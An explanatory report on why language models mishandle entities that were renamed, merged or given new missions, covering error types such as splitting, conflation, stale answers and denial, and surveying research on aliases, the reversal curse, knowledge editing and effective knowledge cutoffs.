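# How language models should handle entities that were renamed, merged or given a new mission

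## What can change about an entity, and what can a model get wrong?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, a fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a large body of text (web pages, books, computer code) that its developer collects up to some date. After that date, organisations, people, products and places may take new names, merge, pass to new owners or start doing different work. Users still ask about them, often under whatever name they last heard, and the model's answers can go wrong in several ways, with different causes and remedies.

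Two older fields of research are relevant to this problem. Entity linking matches a mention in a text to the right entry in a knowledge base, and temporal question answering deals with questions whose correct answer depends on the date. Few studies in either field separate renaming from other kinds of change, so claims about renamed entities are often inferred from work on alternative names or outdated facts.

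An *entity* is a particular organisation, person, product, project or place. A *surface form* is a string of words that people use to refer to it, such as a full name, an abbreviation or a former name. One entity can have many surface forms. Holzmann and Risse (2017), in *Insights into Entity Name Evolution on Wikipedia*, gathered 2,852 name changes for 1,926 places from Wikipedia's lists. Plovdiv, Bulgaria's second-largest city, had the most, with eleven. Kendros, Trimontium and Filibe are all surface forms of Plovdiv. A surface form can also belong to more than one entity. In 1997 the local authority of Thamesdown, in south-west England, took the name Swindon, while the main local bus company kept trading as Thamesdown Transport.

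### Data snapshots and knowledge cutoffs

During training, the developer's software uses the collected text to adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that its predictions improve. The parameters stay fixed once training stops, and what the model can later produce about a company or a town depends on what they retain from the text. The *data snapshot* is the body of text as it stood at collection. The *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which, according to the developer, the training data contains little or nothing. A model with a June cutoff may come out the following winter and stay in use for another year or two. Later events do not reach it unless the developer trains it further or adds *retrieval*, which fetches documents at the time of the question and gives them to the model.

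The word "snapshot" is slightly misleading because it suggests a single moment, whereas training text accumulates over decades and most sentences don't date the facts in them. For example, Holzmann and Risse collected their data in February 2014, and their paper's introduction mentions "the US president Barack Obama". A model trained on that sentence learns an outdated description, and nothing in the wording marks it as old.

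Name changes can also be poorly documented. Holzmann and Risse took the 918 changes for which they had both a year and a Wikipedia article, and checked whether the articles mentioned the old name, the new name and the year. In 38% of cases, the article lacked at least one of these. In the other 572, all three usually appeared close together, within a span of three sentences about two-thirds of the time. Under Wikipedia's guidelines, editors should move an article to the new name and leave a redirect at the old one, but the redirect does not show that an official renaming was the reason. The study covers places on Wikipedia and involves no language models. Still, training data commonly includes Wikipedia, so it seems fair to infer that a model will often be trained on an old name and a new one without a sentence that connects them.

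### Kinds of change event

A *change event* is a dated event that alters an entity's name, identity, ownership, role or mission. Eight kinds cover most cases.

| Change event | What happens | Same entity before and after? |
|---|---|---|
| Rename | An entity takes a new name | Yes |
| Merger of equals | Two entities combine to form a new one | No. The new entity has two predecessors |
| Absorption | One entity takes in another | The absorbing entity continues; the other loses its separate existence |
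| Split | One entity divides into several | It varies. One part may carry on as the original, or every part may be new |
| Purchase with the brand kept | The owner changes and the name stays | Yes |
| Change of role | A person takes up or leaves a post | The person is the same; the job title now refers to someone else |
| Change of mission under the same name | An entity starts doing different work | Yes, though old descriptions no longer fit |
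| Reuse of an old name | Someone else takes a name that another entity bore | No. Two entities share one surface form |

The right-hand column is a simplification, and its answer for mergers is the most debatable. A lawyer who wants to know who inherits a contract may count one of the merged companies as the survivor, while a customer sees a new firm. In *Constraining the Commit Boundary*, a conceptual paper about software agents that decide whether database records refer to the same thing, Beránek (2026) makes the general point that a match good enough for tidying a product catalogue may not be good enough for checking a legal entity's compliance. For everyday questions, it is usually enough to keep the predecessors distinct and give the date of the merger. Registries and knowledge bases have formal relation types for such events. Some renames are harder to handle because people dispute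 them or because a person does not want a former name repeated.

Several real changes also tend to happen at once. On 14 February 2025 the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that studies serious risks from AI, became the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced the new name. Ten days later the minister responsible, Kyle (2025), repeated it in a letter to a parliamentary committee and wrote that it better reflects the institute's focus on risks with security implications. It is less clear whether the mission changed too. Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that the focus had been on security from the start. The same release rules out a focus on bias or freedom of speech and announces a criminal misuse team that will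 work with the Home Office. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* treats all this as "a significant shift in the institute's mission". On either reading it is the same institute. A model can state the new name as fact, but it should attribute any claim about the mission to whoever made it.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has changed both owner and name. It bought X Holdings, the owner of the social network X, with effect from 28 March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI's parent company with effect from 2 February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, gives both dates. SpaceX kept the xAI brand for some months, then replaced it with SpaceXAI, as the trade site it-daily reported in *xAI Becomes SpaceXAI as Musk Completes the Rebrand*. On 4 October 2026,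 Elon Musk posted that the unit would change its name again, following President Trump's push for the term "super intelligence", according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). By December the trade press was using the name SpaceXSI. The correct answer to "Who makes Grok?" has therefore changed from xAI to SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI within a year, although the business is the same.

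The third case comes from the same business. In August 2026 it bought Cursor, a popular code editor with AI built in, and at first kept the name. On 30 November it renamed the editor Grok Build (Cornelißen, 2026, *Cursor wird Grok Build*). That name already belonged to a coding agent that runs from the terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands (xAI, *Introducing Grok Build*). Bloomberg had covered the agent's launch in May (*Musk’s xAI Unveils First Coding Agent in Bid to Rival Anthropic*, 2026). Both products now share the brand, with the editor as the Grok Build desktop app and the older terminal tool as its companion (Faisal, 2026, *Cursor Is Now Grok Build*). "Grok Build" can therefore refer to one program in an article from June 2026 and a different one in an article from December 2026.

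The renamed editor is still the same product for a subscriber, but largely a different one for an engineer who wants to know how the program works inside. Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, argues that the change goes far beyond the name, and Faisal relays the company's statement that it rewrote the app from scratch. The company also promises that the editor and its users' sessions will keep working as before. From 7 December 2026, users who mention the tool in Slack, GitHub and other apps are to type "@Build" instead of "@Cursor". Cornelißen advises teams to search their templates and bots for the old mention, and notes that the announcement does not specify what "@Cursor" will do after that date. A model that still recommends "@Cursor" then may be giving an instruction that no longer works.

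### An invented example: the Northgate Institute

A made-up case with fixed dates is easier to reason about than a real one, because real cases keep changing and some models' training data covers more of them than others'. The Northgate Institute, its successors and its partner are fictional. The example model's training data ends in June 2024, and the user asks in December 2026.

| Date | Event | Coverage in the model's data |
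|---|---|---|
| 2015 | The Northgate Institute opens, to test the safety of food | Ample, over nine years |
| March 2024 | It takes the name Halden Centre | Thin |
| June 2024 | The model's data ends | |
| January 2025 | It merges with Orme Laboratory to form Halden Orme | None |
| March 2026 | Halden Orme turns from food to drug testing | None |

The first event after the founding is a plain rename, so Northgate and the Halden Centre are one entity. The merger is between equals, so Halden Orme is a new entity with two predecessors. The last event is a change of mission under the same name. If the user asks what the Northgate Institute does, a full and correct answer is roughly that it became the Halden Centre in March 2024 and merged into Halden Orme in January 2025, and that Halden Orme has tested drugs since March 2026. The model can't produce the second half of that answer from its training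 data.

### Five errors

Suppose a user asks for a list of food-safety laboratories, and the model lists both the Northgate Institute and the Halden Centre. This error is *splitting*, which means treating one entity with two names as two entities. Thin coverage makes it more likely, because the model has trained on nine years of text with one name, about three months with the other, and few sentences that connect them. Beránek uses "split failure" for leaving one entity in disconnected clusters of records, and "temporal discontinuity" for treating past states of a continuing entity as separate entities. The paper also describes how such a mistake could become entrenched in a system that searches for evidence. A wrong guess about identity shapes the next query, the query returns pages that fit the guess, and the system treats those pages as confirmation. Beránek offers this as a possible mechanism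 and reports no experiments, but a search for "Halden Centre" alone may well return only pages that never mention Northgate.

*Conflation* is the opposite mistake, treating two different entities as one. Suppose the user pastes in a news item about Halden Orme and asks how old the organisation is. The model takes the unfamiliar name for a longer version of "Halden Centre" and answers that it dates from 2015. That date belongs to only one predecessor, and the answer leaves out Orme Laboratory. Reused names can also cause conflation. Beránek describes "entity substitution", in which a prominent namesake displaces the less prominent entity that the user meant. This could happen with a question about the terminal tool of May 2026, because a much better-known editor now shares its name.

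A *stale answer* was once true and is given as if it still were. "The Northgate Institute tests the safety of food" is stale because the name went out of use in March 2024. "The Halden Centre tests the safety of food" is the best answer that the model's data can support, but by December 2026 it is stale too. A model that had learned every sentence about the rename would still give it. A more recent document would help, as would a *hedge*, a statement of what the model is unsure of (here, that the answer holds as of mid-2024). Beránek calls the corresponding fault in database work "temporal misalignment", where the system has the right entity but attaches an obsolete state to it.

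In *misdating*, the model places a name, role or change event at the wrong time. It might know that Northgate became the Halden Centre but wrongly put the change in 2021, or state that the institute already had its new name when it published a report in 2018. It would be fine to write that "the Halden Centre, then the Northgate Institute," published the report, because this makes clear which name was in use at the time. Organisations sometimes have good reasons to apply their current structure to past records. SpaceX recast its past accounts to include the results of xAI and X Holdings for every period shown, and its filing explains that it did so because the companies were under common control. Without that explanation, the figures would make it look as if SpaceX owned both businesses earlier than it did, and a model trained on copies that omit it could plausibly repeat the mistake.

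*Denial* is rejecting a user's true report of a change because the change is missing from the model's data. Suppose a user writes that Halden Orme switched to drug testing this year and asks how to send in a sample. The model replies that no such organisation exists, or that the user must mean the Halden Centre, which tests food. But the model's data ends in June 2024, so it is no evidence about March 2026. The model need not accept the report either, since users misremember things and sometimes make them up. It can reply that its information stops in June 2024 and that it cannot confirm the change. The risk of denial is greatest when the old facts are well established. If a user said that Cursor is now Grok Build, a model with data up to the summer of 2026 could answer that Grok Build is a separate tool that runs in the terminal, and every source in its training data would support that answer.

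## Why does a model know a fact under one name and miss it under another?

A language model computes its answer from the words of the question, including the name. "Northgate Institute" and "Halden Centre" are therefore different inputs and may produce different answers, even when they refer to the same organization. The model has no equivalent of a database entry that links every name and fact to a single identifier. Most experiments on this problem use nicknames, abbreviations or changed product details, so applying their results to renames is an inference.

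### The same question with a different name

Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, built RedirectQA, a set of factual questions in which only the subject's name varies. They took the facts from Wikidata, a public database that records each fact as a subject, a relation and a value (David Guetta, occupation, DJ), and the other names from Wikipedia's redirects. RedirectQA has 14,672 facts and 15,888 pairs of questions, one with the Wikipedia title and one with another name for the same subject. Thirteen models answered the questions without access to any documents.

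Pythia-12B, a 2023 model with 12 billion parameters, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but answered "actor" when asked about Jack Back, a pseudonym of his. Sometimes another name is a better cue than the Wikipedia title. The same model answered "baseball" when asked which sport José García Castro played, but correctly answered "soccer" when the question used his nickname, Pepillo II.

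Nishida and colleagues call a pair consistent if the model gets both questions right or both wrong. No model was fully consistent, and the type of name made a clear difference:

- Spelling variants, such as a missing accent or a change of capitals, had the highest consistency.
- Common errors, such as misspellings, generally came in between.
- Alternative names and abbreviations had the lowest. Initialisms such as "NYT" were especially hard, while longer versions of a name were easier, possibly because they share words with the title.

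The ranking changed little when the researchers reworded the questions. Larger models tended to be more consistent than smaller ones of the same family, with exceptions.

In a pilot experiment on PopQA, an older question set, Pythia-12B was right under one name and wrong under the other in 23.7% of 14,489 pairs. The published counts imply that it answered 7,106 of the questions correctly with the Wikipedia title, but missed about 40% of those with the other name. When it failed with the title, it answered correctly with the other name only about 8% of the time.

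RedirectQA includes 979 questions with former names, the category closest to this report's subject, but the paper gives no separate result for them. It groups them with birth names, surnames, pseudonyms and many other kinds of name, and this group is the least consistent. A new name that keeps most of the old words (AI Safety Institute, AI Security Institute) may well cause less trouble than one that replaces them all, as with Northgate and Halden. The test doesn't cover reused names, because the researchers removed any alternative name that matched another entity's label in Wikidata. The models tested are also small or old by late 2026. The largest open one has 32 billion parameters, and the only proprietary one is the July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini.

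### Does text about the old name help with the new one?

If the example model learned about each name separately, its nine years of text about Northgate would not help it answer questions about the Halden Centre. If it learned about the entity as a whole, the name used in a question would hardly matter.

Nishida and colleagues looked for evidence on this in the ten models whose training text is public. They used an entity-linking program to count how often the text mentioned each entity under any name (entity frequency) and how often under the exact name in the question (surface frequency). The two counts rise together, so a simple correlation can't separate them, and the researchers used partial correlations instead. To isolate entity frequency, they used straight-line fits to predict both entity frequency and accuracy from surface frequency, subtracted the predictions, and correlated what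 remained. They then did the same with the two frequencies swapped, using logarithms of the counts throughout.

| Partial correlation with accuracy, lowest and highest of ten models | Questions with the Wikipedia title | Questions with another name |
|---|---|---|
| Entity frequency | 0.102 to 0.197 | 0.065 to 0.151 |
| Surface frequency | −0.084 to 0.010 | 0.033 to 0.114 |

When a question uses an entity's usual title, the count of that exact name adds almost no predictive value beyond the total count across all the entity's names. For other names, both counts matter, which suggests that text using the name in the question helps, and so does text using a different name for the entity. In OLMo 2 32B, the largest of the ten models, the name's own count was the better predictor (0.114 against 0.065 for the total).

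These relationships are weak. A correlation of 0.15 accounts for only about 2% of the variation in accuracy, and the study did not test the relationships by changing the training data. Still, they suggest a result between the two extremes. If renames behave like other aliases, a model should do better on the Halden Centre than three months of text would suggest, but worse than on Northgate. The analysis does not cover names coined after the data snapshot, because the researchers dropped every name that the linking program never found in the training text.

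A model could make up for thin coverage if it recognised that two names refer to the same entity. Nishida and colleagues tested this on Pythia-12B with yes-or-no questions such as "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?" For each true pair they added two false ones, one with a single wrong letter and one with a similar but different entity. The model accepted 33.4% of the true pairs and rejected 71.1% of the false ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of these two figures, was 0.522, while random guessing would score 0.5.

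The low score may partly reflect an old model that is poor at yes-or-no questions of any kind. The score also doesn't explain the differences between types of name, because Pythia-12B scored about the same on initialisms as on long names, even though its factual answers were much less consistent for initialisms.

### What happens when the name is hidden

Newer models know far more, but they too depend on names to some extent. *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on facts about technology, tennis players and actors. The researchers took a true statement, replaced the name with "the subject", and asked the model to choose another true statement about the same subject from a list. The wrong options concerned others of the same gender, similar prominence and roughly the same period, so that the model could not rule them out by a pronoun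 or a date. As a control, the researchers put the name back into the question.

| Subjects | GPT-5.4, with name | GPT-5.4, name hidden | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with name | Claude Sonnet 4.6, name hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, well known | 97.6% | 92.5% | 98.8% | 96.1% |
| Technology, little known | 89.1% | 76.6% | 91.6% | 80.7% |
| Tennis, well known | 93.4% | 87.3% | 93.4% | 88.1% |
| Tennis, little known | 85.1% | 78.0% | 84.8% | 79.1% |
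| Actors, well known | 96.8% | 95.4% | 99.1% | 98.5% |
| Actors, little known | 77.6% | 56.9% | 78.4% | 61.7% |

GPT-5.4 lost 20.6 percentage points on little-known actors and only 1.5 on famous ones. Maharjan and Liu call the name a "mandatory retrieval trigger", which seems too strong for the famous actors. Their task also requires the model to work out who the subject is before it can recall anything else, and this extra step may cause some of the loss.

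ShadowBench hides a name without replacing it, so it does not simulate a rename. It does suggest that a rename would harm small organisations more than famous ones. A large company's new name will probably appear beside the old one in thousands of articles, and a strong model has many other ways to reach the facts. For a regional food laboratory, there are few such articles and few other ways to reach the facts.

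The experiment also suggests how a model might cope with a new name. When models wrote out their reasoning, they often named the hidden subject first and then answered as if the name had been in the question. To test whether this mattered, Maharjan and Liu took 50 questions that the model Qwen3-8B had answered correctly and told it not to mention the name while reasoning. Accuracy fell from 100% to 63%. That probably overstates the effect, because accuracy that starts at 100% can only fall, and the unusual instruction may itself disrupt the reasoning. Still, a model that reasons could plausibly handle "Halden Centre" the same way, by recalling the older name and then the facts that go with it, provided the new name leads it to the old one.

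### Why the direction of a sentence matters

A model trained on the announcement of a rename may still be unable to recall the old name when given the new one. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues showed that a model can learn "A is B" without learning "B is A". They fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama models on invented facts, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models were no more likely to give Hawthorne's name than a random one. In a separate test on facts about real people, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

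The likely reason is that training teaches a model to predict later words from earlier ones. "The Northgate Institute is now called the Halden Centre" gives it practice at producing the new name from the old. When a user asks about the Halden Centre, the model needs to produce the old name from the new, which it would learn from a sentence like "the Halden Centre, formerly the Northgate Institute". Given the reversal curse, a model's success should depend on which wording its data contains and which name the user starts from. Training data collected soon after a rename may contain mostly announcements, and if these put the old name first, the model will be better at getting from the old name to the new one than the reverse.

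Later papers narrowed the original claim. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Olga Golovneva and colleagues reduced the problem by training models on text in both directions while keeping names intact. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Zhengkai Lin and colleagues found that models could often answer the reversed question if it was multiple-choice and so included both A and B, but only for facts learned as "name is description", not "description is name". The curse also applies only to facts recalled from training. If the prompt contains "A is B", models can usually infer that B is A.

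These papers study people, descriptions and family relations, so applying them to renames is an inference. In the celebrity test, the famous child's name is also far more common in training text than the parent's, which could explain part of the gap between 79% and 33%. Renames have a similar imbalance because the old name has usually appeared in text for years, and in a real case it would be hard to separate the effect of this imbalance from the effect the papers describe.

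### Newer facts that a model stores but does not recall

When a fact has changed, models also show knowledge on multiple-choice questions that they don't show on open questions. *When Facts Change* (Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called evolveQA, built from dated announcements about Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud-computing services and from the World Health Organization's reports on disease outbreaks. One question asks in how many regions Amazon offers a search service called Kendra. For each of 12 models, the correct answer was the latest one published before that model's knowledge cutoff, so no model lost marks for not knowing about later events.

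Depending on the model and the subject area, accuracy ranged from 12% to 51% on open questions and from 53% to 76% on multiple-choice questions about the same facts. Many of the failures on open questions were stale answers, which made up between 23% and 54% of all responses. Nakshatri and colleagues then checked how the model had done on the multiple-choice version of each question that it had answered with outdated information. It had picked the current option in 32% of these cases for the disease reports, 41% for Microsoft's services and 45% for Amazon's. (These are shares of the stale answers, so the shares of all questions are smaller.)

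Nakshatri and colleagues conclude that a model often has the newer fact in its parameters but gives the older one when it has to answer without options. This seems partly right. Seeing the current answer in a list, like seeing a familiar name, can bring out knowledge the model would otherwise not use. But some of the correct choices are luck, since a model that guesses among four options will pick the current one a quarter of the time. Some of the wrong options were also too easy to rule out. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell by about 15 points on both Amazon's services and the disease reports when the researchers looked only at questions about replaced facts that had old answers among the options. So the figures probably overstate the share of facts that are stored but not recalled.

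Telling the model exactly which product and which property the question concerned raised accuracy on open questions by up to 11 points, while giving it the current date generally did not help. This fits the idea that the model needs a more specific cue than the date to recall newer facts.

evolveQA varies the facts and leaves the names alone. If the finding carries over to names, a model might write "AI Safety Institute" when it drafts a paragraph from memory, yet choose "AI Security Institute" when it sees both. A single stale answer would then be poor evidence that the model had never learned of the change. The new name in a user's question might also bring out more recent facts than the old name would, because recent text tends to use the recent name. No experiment here tests that directly.

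### Why a model may decline under one name and answer under another

A model can also respond to an unfamiliar name by saying that it doesn't know. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, a 2024 paper, Javier Ferrando and colleagues traced this choice partly to *features*, which are patterns of activity inside a model that track something recognisable. They found features in Google's Gemma 2 models that respond to whether the model recognises a name, and the same features worked for sports players, films, cities and songs. Artificially strengthening the "unknown" feature made a chat model refuse questions about entities it knew, while strengthening the "known" feature led it to make up details about entities it didn't know.

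*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their account, the model tends by default to say that it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress that default. This can lead to a wrong answer when the name is familiar but the model lacks the particular fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write.

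Neither paper tests renamed entities, but the same mechanism could affect them. A model whose training data ends in mid-2025 has trained on plenty of text about xAI, so that name would suppress the default refusal whether or not the facts are still true, and the model would answer confidently with what was true in 2025. The name SpaceXSI is missing from its data, so the same question under that name may get a refusal. The user could easily conclude that the model knows about the old company but not the new one, when it has the same outdated knowledge in both cases.

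Names that a model partly recognizes may cause the most trouble. "SpaceXSI" contains the name of a famous rocket company, which could be enough to suppress the refusal and produce an answer about rockets. The model might recognize "Halden Centre" well enough to attempt an answer but not well enough to recall when the institute opened.

### Does a fact changed under one name change under the others?

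The experiments so far compare a model's answers under different names. A more direct test is to change a fact inside the model under one name and then ask about it under another. *Knowledge editing* replaces a particular fact by adjusting some of the model's parameters, so that the model answers, for instance, that Apple developed the Chrome browser. If two names lead to the same stored fact, an edit under one should also change the answer under the other.

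Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, included a subject-aliasing test in their benchmark RippleEdits. If an edit changes a fact about a subject, the model should also give the new answer when asked about the subject under any of its Wikidata aliases. For example, after an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the model should name that sibling when asked about Prince Roger Nelson.

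In early results, accuracy on subject aliasing was at least 86.8% in every setting, even though the editing methods averaged only 38% to 66% across all six of the benchmark's tests, most of which concern facts that follow from the edit. The selection of edits and questions probably explains part of the apparent conflict with RedirectQA, where changing the name often changed the answer. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had succeeded under the original name, and only test questions that the model could answer before the edit. The second condition should remove many of the aliases under which the model never knew the fact.

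Two widely used editing methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, record the model's internal activity at the last token of the subject's name and treat it as a key. They then adjust the weights of certain layers so that this key retrieves the new value. AlphaEdit also restricts the adjustment to directions that should leave a sample of other knowledge untouched. Neither method creates a separate key for an alias, so the alias presumably reflects the edit only if it produces similar activity.

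Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, reported that on 100 single edits to facts about popular entities, AlphaEdit scored 100% on subject aliasing and MEMIT scored 13.1%. MEMIT also scored 7.4% on a test of whether the model keeps other correct values, such as Prince's real siblings. This suggests that MEMIT's edits had damaged the model more generally, and that its low aliasing score does not reflect a problem with names alone.

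The difference between MEMIT and AlphaEdit almost disappeared in a larger test. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 839 edits in sequential batches of ten and edited related facts along with each one. On Llama 3 8B, MEMIT scored 61.1% on subject aliasing and AlphaEdit 62.6%, although 95% and 99% of their edits, respectively, succeeded under the original name. The paper's new method reached 73.3%. The two tests' protocols differ too much to show which of the older methods handles aliases better, but AlphaEdit, which had a perfect score on single edits, failed more than a third of the alias questions in the larger test.

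A high score on subject aliasing can also be misleading, because an edit that spreads to everything will spread to aliases too. In a preliminary analysis with the model GPT-J, Huang and colleagues found that five editing methods disturbed an average of 65% of the nearby facts that should have stayed the same. A convincing result would need to show the new answer under every name of the entity and under none of its neighbours' names.

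Attempts to delete knowledge have had similar results. Maharjan and Liu used three methods to make Qwen3-8B forget Elon Musk, then asked it questions that described Musk without naming him, all of which it had answered correctly before the training. It still got 58% to 69% of them right, and it wrote Musk's name in its reasoning about nine times out of ten. The training had weakened its answers to direct questions about Musk, but the model could still use much of what it knew when a question only described him.

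A developer who corrects a fact about a renamed organisation should therefore check the correction under the former name, the abbreviation and any other names. The experiment closest to an actual rename would edit the name change into the model, for example "the Northgate Institute is now called the Halden Centre", and then test whether everything the model knew about Northgate had become available under the new name. None of these editing studies reports such a test.

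## Why does a model misdate a change?

A model can connect an organisation's two names and still put the change in the wrong year, or describe the organisation as it was long before the training data ended. Its knowledge of any single entity usually thins out gradually, and often well before the stated knowledge cutoff, although a cutoff suggests full knowledge up to one date and none after it.

### What a stated cutoff leaves out

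Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the term *effective cutoff* in *Dated Data* for the date of the source version that best matches a model's knowledge. They measured each model's *perplexity* on monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts a text better, so the month with the lowest average perplexity is the effective cutoff.

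RedPajama, an open model, had a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023 in its training data, but its effective cutoff for Wikipedia was mid-2019. Researchers who searched the data found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. Most of these came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. Each new round of collection picks up many old pages again, so a 2023 round includes copies of Wikipedia articles as they stood in 2016. Developers run programs to remove duplicates, but these miss copies that differ by a few words or only in spacing.

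Removing duplicates more strictly can also make a model's knowledge older. The Pile, a public training set, deliberately includes its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and models trained on it have an effective cutoff of that month. A version of Pythia trained on the Pile without the duplicates has an earlier effective cutoff.

These models are several years old, and developers may clean their data better now. But the same thing could easily happen to a renamed organisation. A directory page from 2019 that lists the Northgate Institute might enter the example model's data several times, most recently in spring 2024, after the institute had become the Halden Centre.

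*Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) explains that a training set contains less about an event just before its cutoff than about an equally important older one, because other sites need time to cite and copy new material. Some developers now acknowledge this. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists two dates for each Claude model, a "training data cutoff" and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* gives a training data cutoff of July 2025 and a reliable knowledge cutoff of January 2025. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives only one date per model, so a user who reads nothing else won't learn of the gap.

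Even the more cautious date is an average over all topics. Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* describes coverage as thin on anything "rare, recent, or niche", and the renaming of a regional food laboratory three months before the data ends is all three.

### Where knowledge ends in practice

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven per week. They chose questions that nobody could have answered reliably before the news broke, such as when an actor died. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2 by how well it matched the reference answer. The researchers then used a statistical method to find the dates at which each tested model's scores suddenly fell.

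| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Dates at which scores fell | Refusals after the last fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | 32% |

The stated cutoff was about right for Grok-4, but GPT-OSS-120B's scores fell ten months before its stated cutoff. Asking the models for their cutoffs produced less accurate dates, November 2023 for Grok-4 and September 2021 for GPT-OSS-120B.

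Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on those from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later ones. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such drops may correspond to separate stages of training, with less data in the later stages. That may be right, but five of the models they list, from four developers, first drop in the second half of February 2023. That pattern looks more like the result of a common cause, such as a shared source of web text or harder questions from that point on. Either way, a model can be noticeably weaker on events from the last two years before its cutoff.

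Scores can also fall because a model is cautious. The prompt told models to write "I don't know" when they didn't know, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for nearly half the questions in its middle period. The model may know some of the answers it declined to give. It might, for example, know about events after its stated cutoff. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn about this problem for forecasting tests in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. A stated cutoff may cover only the main training text, while the examples that developers use in later training are more recent.

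Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a cutoff of October 2023 when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. It replied that there was "no public record" of a specific meeting. When the prompt said that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November, and the correct city. The researchers can't confirm that the model had learned about the meeting, because newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit and it could have guessed the date. Still, the example suggests that stating a cutoff in the prompt can change whether a model answers a question.

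### What changes when the prompt gives the date

Many developers put today's date in the prompt, which ought to help a model notice that its information is old. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* that adding the date changes the year a model states far more than the tenses it uses.

Researchers used two measures of the year a model treats as current. The *declarative* year is the one the model gives when asked directly, averaged over ten wordings of the question. To find the *associative* year, they gave the model the openings "In 1960 there", "In 1961 there" and so on, and compared the probability of a past-tense verb as the next word ("was", "were") with that of a present or future one ("is", "are", "will"). The associative year is the first for which the present and future forms are more likely.

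When the prompt contains no date, the associative and declarative years roughly agree in instruction-trained models, and both fall within a year of the training cutoff. The associative year forms in the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns which verbs follow which years. For example, in text written before 2025, "In 2025 there" mostly continues with "will". The declarative year settles only later, when developers fine-tune the model on example conversations.

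The researchers then told models that the current year was some other year, trying all 351 years from 1900 to 2250.

| Model | Stated year matches the prompt | Year implied by tenses matches the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, fine-tuned with a year in its prompt | 94.6% | 1.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

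For OLMo 2 1B, the year implied by the tenses stayed between 2019 and 2030, whatever the prompt said. Fine-tuning on text in which every year had been shifted changed the stated year accurately, but the tenses matched the target year in only one of eight models. Direct edits to the parameters could change either the stated year or the implied one, but no edit changed both.

The test is harder than ordinary use. Few users tell a model that it is 1900 or 2250, and the score counts only exact matches. The paper gives no separate result for a realistic shift of two or three years forward. The test also measures next-word probabilities, so the model cannot reason about the date first. Even so, the results make it doubtful that a date in the prompt will reliably correct a model's tenses.

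This could lead a model to use the wrong tense for a renamed organisation. If the prompt says it is December 2026, the example model may give the year correctly and still write "The Northgate Institute is a food-safety laboratory", because for nine years nearly every text about Northgate used the present tense. If an article from May 2024 had announced a merger for the following January, the model might write that the institute "will merge". This is an inference, since the main test used years, not organisations. In a smaller test with named events and no year, four versions of OLMo 2 preferred the past tense throughout, even for the 2028 Olympics, which suggests that they did not base the tense on the event's date.

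van Adrichem and colleagues also asked the OLMo 2 models for the latest instance of 18 recurring events, such as the most recent host of the Winter Olympics. Before instruction training, the models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff for only 4% of prompts, and a real but older answer for 81%. Instruction training raised the share of current answers to 25%, while the models declined 54% of the prompts. These prompts contained no date, so they don't show whether one would help. The evolveQA test, described earlier, did try this on changed product facts, and the date generally made no difference.

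### Denial of events after the cutoff

The date a model assumes matters more when a user reports something new. A model that assumes it is 2024 will treat a report from 2026 as mistaken or made up. The documented cases of this are striking, but measurements are fewer and harder to interpret.

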